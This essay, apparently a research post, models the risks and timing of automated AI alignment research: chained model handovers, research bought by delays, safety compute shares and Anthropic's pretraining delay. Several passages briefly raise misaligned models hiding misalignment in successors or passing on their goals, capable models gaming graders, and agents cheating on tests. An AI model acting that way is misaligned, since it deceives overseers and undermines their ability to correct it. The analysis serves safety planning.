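In an Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which is a small example of the second step. The plan is appealing because nobody has to supervise a system much more capable than the one before it.

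When each AI model helps align its successor, small risks of failure accumulate. Suppose there are ten handovers, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound, meaning that the new model is aligned well enough to help with the next. The probability that all ten are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For the whole chain to have a 95% chance of being sound, each handover would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

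Real handovers are unlikely to be independent. The table shows how much this could matter, again with invented numbers.

| Assumption about the ten handovers | Chance that all are sound |
|---|---|
| Each has an independent 95% chance | 60% |
| All succeed or fail together, with a 95% chance of success | 95% |
| The chance of failure starts at 5% and halves each time | 90% |
| Developers notice and repair half of the failures | 78% |
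| The chance of success starts at 99% and falls by two points each time | 34% |

If each handover still has a 95% chance of going well, the whole chain is more likely to succeed when the handovers succeed or fail for the same reason than when they are independent. For example, if every handover depends on whether one training method works, a method that works the first time will work the other nine times too. Shared failures were worse in the earlier case of ten studies with a common flaw, because one good study could reveal the problem, but they are better here because one bad handover can ruin the chain.

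A well-aligned model that is better at alignment research than its predecessor should also make the next handover more reliable. Developers can repair a failure if they notice it early enough, particularly if they keep older models they have reason to trust and use them to check the new one.

Other effects would make later handovers riskier. More capable models may be better at working out what their graders want, so good test results would be weaker evidence of alignment. A misaligned generation of models could also help hide misalignment in its successor or pass on its own goals, which would make later failures more likely and harder to repair.

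We also can't safely assume that each generation of models will resemble the last. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the organisation now puts more effort into studying how scheming might arise in future systems than into testing current ones, because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but some alignment-relevant behaviours became much more or less common. Predictions improved when the researchers also considered how much each behaviour helped the model to score well.

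A short automated phase makes the plan harder to carry out. If it lasts six months and includes ten handovers, developers have about 18 days for each, including the time to train the new model, study it and repair any problems. They could make fewer handovers. If each of five handovers had an independent 95% chance of being sound, there would be a 77% chance that all five were. But with fewer handovers, each new model would be a larger step beyond the one that helped to align it, so a 95% chance would be harder to achieve.

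## How much research a delay buys, and how much AI labour goes to safety

Developers would have more time for each handover if they slowed capabilities research, and automation makes extra time more valuable. If capabilities research stops for D years while R alignment researchers continue with a speed-up of a, the stop adds this many researcher-years to W:

**R·a·D**

For 200 researchers without AI help, a one-month stop adds 17 researcher-years. With a tenfold speed-up, it adds 167.

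The value of a delay therefore depends on when it happens. In the earlier example with equal tenfold speed-ups, W is 1,400 researcher-years and the chance of failing to solve alignment is 62%. A six-month stop before automation raises W to 1,500 and lowers that chance to 61%, while the same stop during the automated phase raises W to 2,400 and lowers the chance to 54%. Halving the speed of capabilities research throughout the automated phase has the same effect as the later stop, because the phase then lasts a year instead of six months.

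Late time is also valuable for a reason that doesn't depend on automation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive people or act in the world to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the problems that researchers want to understand.

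Waiting for the most productive moment is risky, though. People have to recognise that moment, and by then they may already be using dangerous systems. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a long wait before doing extra safety research helped only slightly, and only under particular assumptions. A company that pauses alone also has limited time before its rivals catch up.

### The research in a one-month lead

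In 2023 Finnveden estimated how much alignment research a cautious group of companies or countries could do before its rivals caught up. In his example, the group is some months ahead of everyone else. It advances as fast as its rivals until further progress would create a significant risk of AI taking over. Then it stops capabilities research and puts all its effort into alignment.

A one-month lead need not shrink as progress accelerates. If rivals go through the same stages a month later, they also get each speed-up a month later. The leading group still has a month when it stops, and it can do far more research in that month than it could in a month at the start.

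Finnveden assumed that the group had trained its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The group runs copies of the model on the chips it used for training. Together they produce about 20 million tokens a second.
2. One copy produces 50 tokens a second, so 400,000 copies can run at once.
3. It takes 100 tokens to make as much progress as a human researcher makes in a second. Ten copies working in parallel write ten tokens each, so 400,000 copies are equivalent to 40,000 researchers.
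4. At 50 tokens a second, each copy writes its ten tokens in a fifth of a second, which makes the AI researchers five times as fast as people. They also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so they do 15 months of work in a month.

Finnveden's own answer was 15,000 researchers working for 15 months, which seems to be a slip. At 100 tokens per researcher-second, 20 million tokens a second equal the work of 200,000 people who never rest. Dividing that by five, the speed of each AI researcher while it is working, gives the number of AI researchers. Finnveden appears to have divided by 15 instead, which counts the longer working day twice and gives about 13,000, or 15,000 with his unrounded token rate.

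The corrected figure is 50,000 researcher-years for each month of lead, and the published one is about 19,000. Both are far more than the 17 researcher-years of work that 200 people do in a month. Adding 50,000 researcher-years to the 1,400 in the earlier example would cut the chance of failure from 62% to 10%, while adding 19,000 would cut it to 23%.

#### Why the true figure could be much lower

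The exchange rate of 100 tokens per researcher-second matters more than the slip, and Finnveden said he had more or less made that number up. If the true figure is 10,000 tokens, with the extra ones produced in parallel, a month of lead yields only 500 researcher-years, and the chance of failure falls only to 57%. A commenter pointed out that a system needing so many tokens would also be harder to develop, because it would have to run for a long time before its trainers could judge its work. Any single exchange rate is unrealistic, because AI is much better at some parts of research than at others.

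Human supervision could reduce the figure further. If checking research takes a tenth as long as doing it, 200 people would need 25 years to check the 50,000 researcher-years produced in one month. Finnveden acknowledged that both the number of supervisors and their speed could limit the research. He also distinguished AI that is safe to use from AI that people can be confident is safe to use. The second is a higher standard and leaves less time for research.

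The lead might not last. If someone stole a copy of the model, the lead would disappear at once, and the cautious group would mainly have helped less careful developers build superintelligence sooner. Keeping the model secret is also expensive, because a company needs customers to pay for its training runs, and serving them tends to reveal how the technology works.

The amount of AI labour that money can buy has grown a great deal since 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One month of spending at the 2026 rate, about $3.3 billion, would pay for about 150 million agent-hours, or 76,000 working years, at the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues' agents cost.

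This is in the same range as Finnveden's figure, but it has the same weakness, since an agent may produce much less in an hour than a researcher does. It also assumes that the company stops serving customers and training models. Spending 5% of the money on automated alignment research would buy about 3,800 working years a month. The share companies give to safety therefore affects the result as much as the length of the delay does.

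### How much computing power goes to safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, when it pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Fortune reported that the company never delivered it and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have become a small share of the company's computing power, because it covered a fixed amount. According to You, the company's spending on computing power grows about threefold a year. At that rate, a fifth of its 2023 spending is less than 1% of its 2026 spending. A pledge of 20% of all future computing power would have provided far more.

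In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety accounted for about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, while research and development driven by AI itself used about 12%. Anthropic argues in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs such information, and expects its own numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

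The 6% figure probably understates how much effort goes into safety. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, cites Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models. But computing power will become a better measure of effort as agents take over the work, because it determines how many of them can run. The figure also covers only one week at one company.

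OpenAI now has a different 20% figure, which is the approximate compute overhead of the safety monitoring it introduced after pausing some of its frontier training in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a lot of compute, and it shows that OpenAI will devote substantial resources to safety measures it considers necessary. But monitoring mostly helps to catch bad behaviour in current systems, and the company could use this much compute on it while doing very little research on how to align its next system.

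#### Taking more from capabilities research or from customers

Because safety's share is so small, a company could increase it a lot without slowing capabilities research much. Suppose Anthropic raised it from 6% to 20%, and the rest all went to capabilities research. Safety would get 3.3 times as much computing power, and capabilities research would get 15% less. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on computing power, capabilities research would slow by 7%, or by up to 15% if the cut also reduced AI labour in proportion.

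Alignment research would become 3.3 times faster only if the extra computing power were used to run more agents as well as more experiments, and people could keep up with the results. If the extra computing power were used only for larger experiments, and the exponent on computing power for alignment research were 0.2, the research would be 27% faster.

The extra computing power could also come from what is used to serve customers. Gan compares the two sources by how much service customers lose. Taking computing power from capabilities research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better AI. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If customers would gain a great deal from the better AI, they lose less by giving up some service now than by waiting.

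In Gan's main scenario, customer-funded safety research, with more done at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule that also takes computing power from capabilities research. The main uncertainty is the model's assumption that extra computing power produces useful safety knowledge, and a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible. But the results suggest that a company unwilling to slow down could still do much more for safety.

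#### Giving safety researchers new models first

Safety researchers also benefit if they can use the best models before capabilities researchers can. In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. As worded, both rules let a company use the model for alignment research in the meantime.

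Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and doubles the speed of both alignment and capabilities research. If alignment researchers can use each model immediately but capabilities researchers must wait 14 days, alignment researchers get 8% more done for the same amount of capability progress. With a 60-day wait, the gain is 50%. These gains depend on alignment researchers using the model well from the first day, when people know least about whether to trust it.

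annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule. A company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model and could then use it only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. This would give people more time to study a model before relying on it. It would also prevent them from using the model for other alignment research during the wait, so it would improve a/c less than Anthropic's rule. The choice between them depends on whether the field is shorter of AI labour or of evidence about its newest models. Given the problems with untrusted researchers, I'd favour testing first and then a period in which only safety researchers can use the model.

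### Why a six-week delay postpones danger by only a few days

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

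He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The figure is small because capabilities research continues during the delay. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's formula, which combines research labour with computing power for experiments, to explain the company's progress. Anthropic still has both, so its staff and agents can keep finding better training methods in smaller experiments, and the January run will benefit from whatever they find. Amodei says this will make up for some of the delay, "but far from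 all".

The company loses six weeks of help from the new model, but it can use its existing models in the meantime. If the new model would make research 7% faster than the best alternative, using the alternative for 42 days would set research back by about three days. The 7% figure is invented to match the estimate, but it shows how six weeks without the new model can mean losing only a few days of progress.

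A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The table shows the median delay in the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland estimated the first two columns. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the project's latest model.

| Wait before using each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
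|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

These delays assume the rule applies throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. They are still fairly short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

#### What the estimate leaves out

The two-to-three-day estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, and Anthropic's steps could reduce risk without changing that date much. Six more weeks of preparation could make the next model better aligned, which matters if that model will help align its successors. Better security also makes theft less likely, and theft was one of the main threats to the lead in Finnveden's example.

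The estimate also covers only the delay in pretraining. If 100 people work on alignment for six weeks, they do about 12 researcher-years of work without AI help, and about 20 at the current speed-up of 1.5 to 2. They could do much more if they stay longer. Some of them will work on security and safeguards instead, but capabilities teams should slow somewhat after losing them.

Other companies might delay too, or they might catch up. Amodei hopes a company with better safety practices will attract staff and customers, and that its competitors will then copy those practices. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have caused the rise.

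#### How long a delay would be enough

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time for alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain less time than that. Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He expects people will need many years of slower progress before they can align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI speeding up safety research.

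Much of this disagreement is about how much AI would speed up alignment research during the delay. In the example with equal tenfold speed-ups, a delay of 126 days lowers the chance of failure from 62% to 56%, and a two-year delay lowers it to 42%. In that case, Lifland's view looks closer to the truth. If AI makes alignment research 100 times faster during the delay, two years lower the chance of failure to 13%, and Amodei's hope seems reasonable. But a hundredfold speed-up is far beyond anything researchers have measured, and the work that people find hardest to check is the least likely to speed up that much.

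Limiting computing power for research might slow progress more than delaying individual models. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's growing supply of computing power explains much of its recent acceleration, and that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration, rather than the 80% METR suggested. If so, c would be below 1.5 instead of 1.8. A cap on computing power for capabilities research would also be more effective, because the extra labour would have fewer experiments to run.

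### What people can prepare before automation

A month of highly automated research is worth much more if people have already decided what to do with it. Suppose 200 researchers with a tenfold speed-up have six weeks to align a model but spend the first two weeks deciding what to measure. If the AI agents have nothing useful to do until then, the researchers lose about 77 researcher-years of work. The same preparation would have taken about eight researcher-years before automation.

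Good measures are probably the most useful thing to prepare, since agents have done best on problems with a score. People can build tests now, keep some secret for a final check, and find out how agents cheat on the rest. Finnveden similarly argued that researchers should have well-defined problems ready in case they can put a huge number of AI systems to work. He thought much of the value of early alignment research might come from learning enough about the problem to make it easier to automate.

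Besides listing problems, a full research agenda has to specify which results depend on others and who will check them. Some experiments take months of training, so researchers may need to start them before the agents that will use the results exist. They can also decide in advance which tasks to give an AI they don't trust and what evidence would make them trust it with more.

Researchers can also prepare methods that are too limited or too expensive for ordinary use. A supervision method that fails for superintelligence may work well enough on the system that helps align the next one. A company with a temporary lead could have people check far more of an AI's work than would be practical in a commercial product. Finnveden warned that a method that makes the AI too weak also removes most of the benefit of using it for research.

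Agreements to slow down need preparation too. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* argues that, without it, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter named in its title, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Amodei thinks outside evaluators with employee-like access are essential for checking whether companies keep such commitments, and Anthropic has begun to work with some.

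An agreement also needs a limit that companies can measure and can't easily evade. OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The limits would stay in place until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would be good but less effective than other approaches. A company could train a very capable model that never used the letter "Z", and its perplexity would make it look less capable than it is. The measure also misses progress made after pretraining.

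Like a company, a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with American rules and then seeking an international agreement. It argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That would preserve some of the American lead, though Lifland doubts that the lead is nearly long enough without an agreement with China.

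In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. If that is right, people have about a year at most to build the tests and negotiate the agreements while they still do much of the research themselves.
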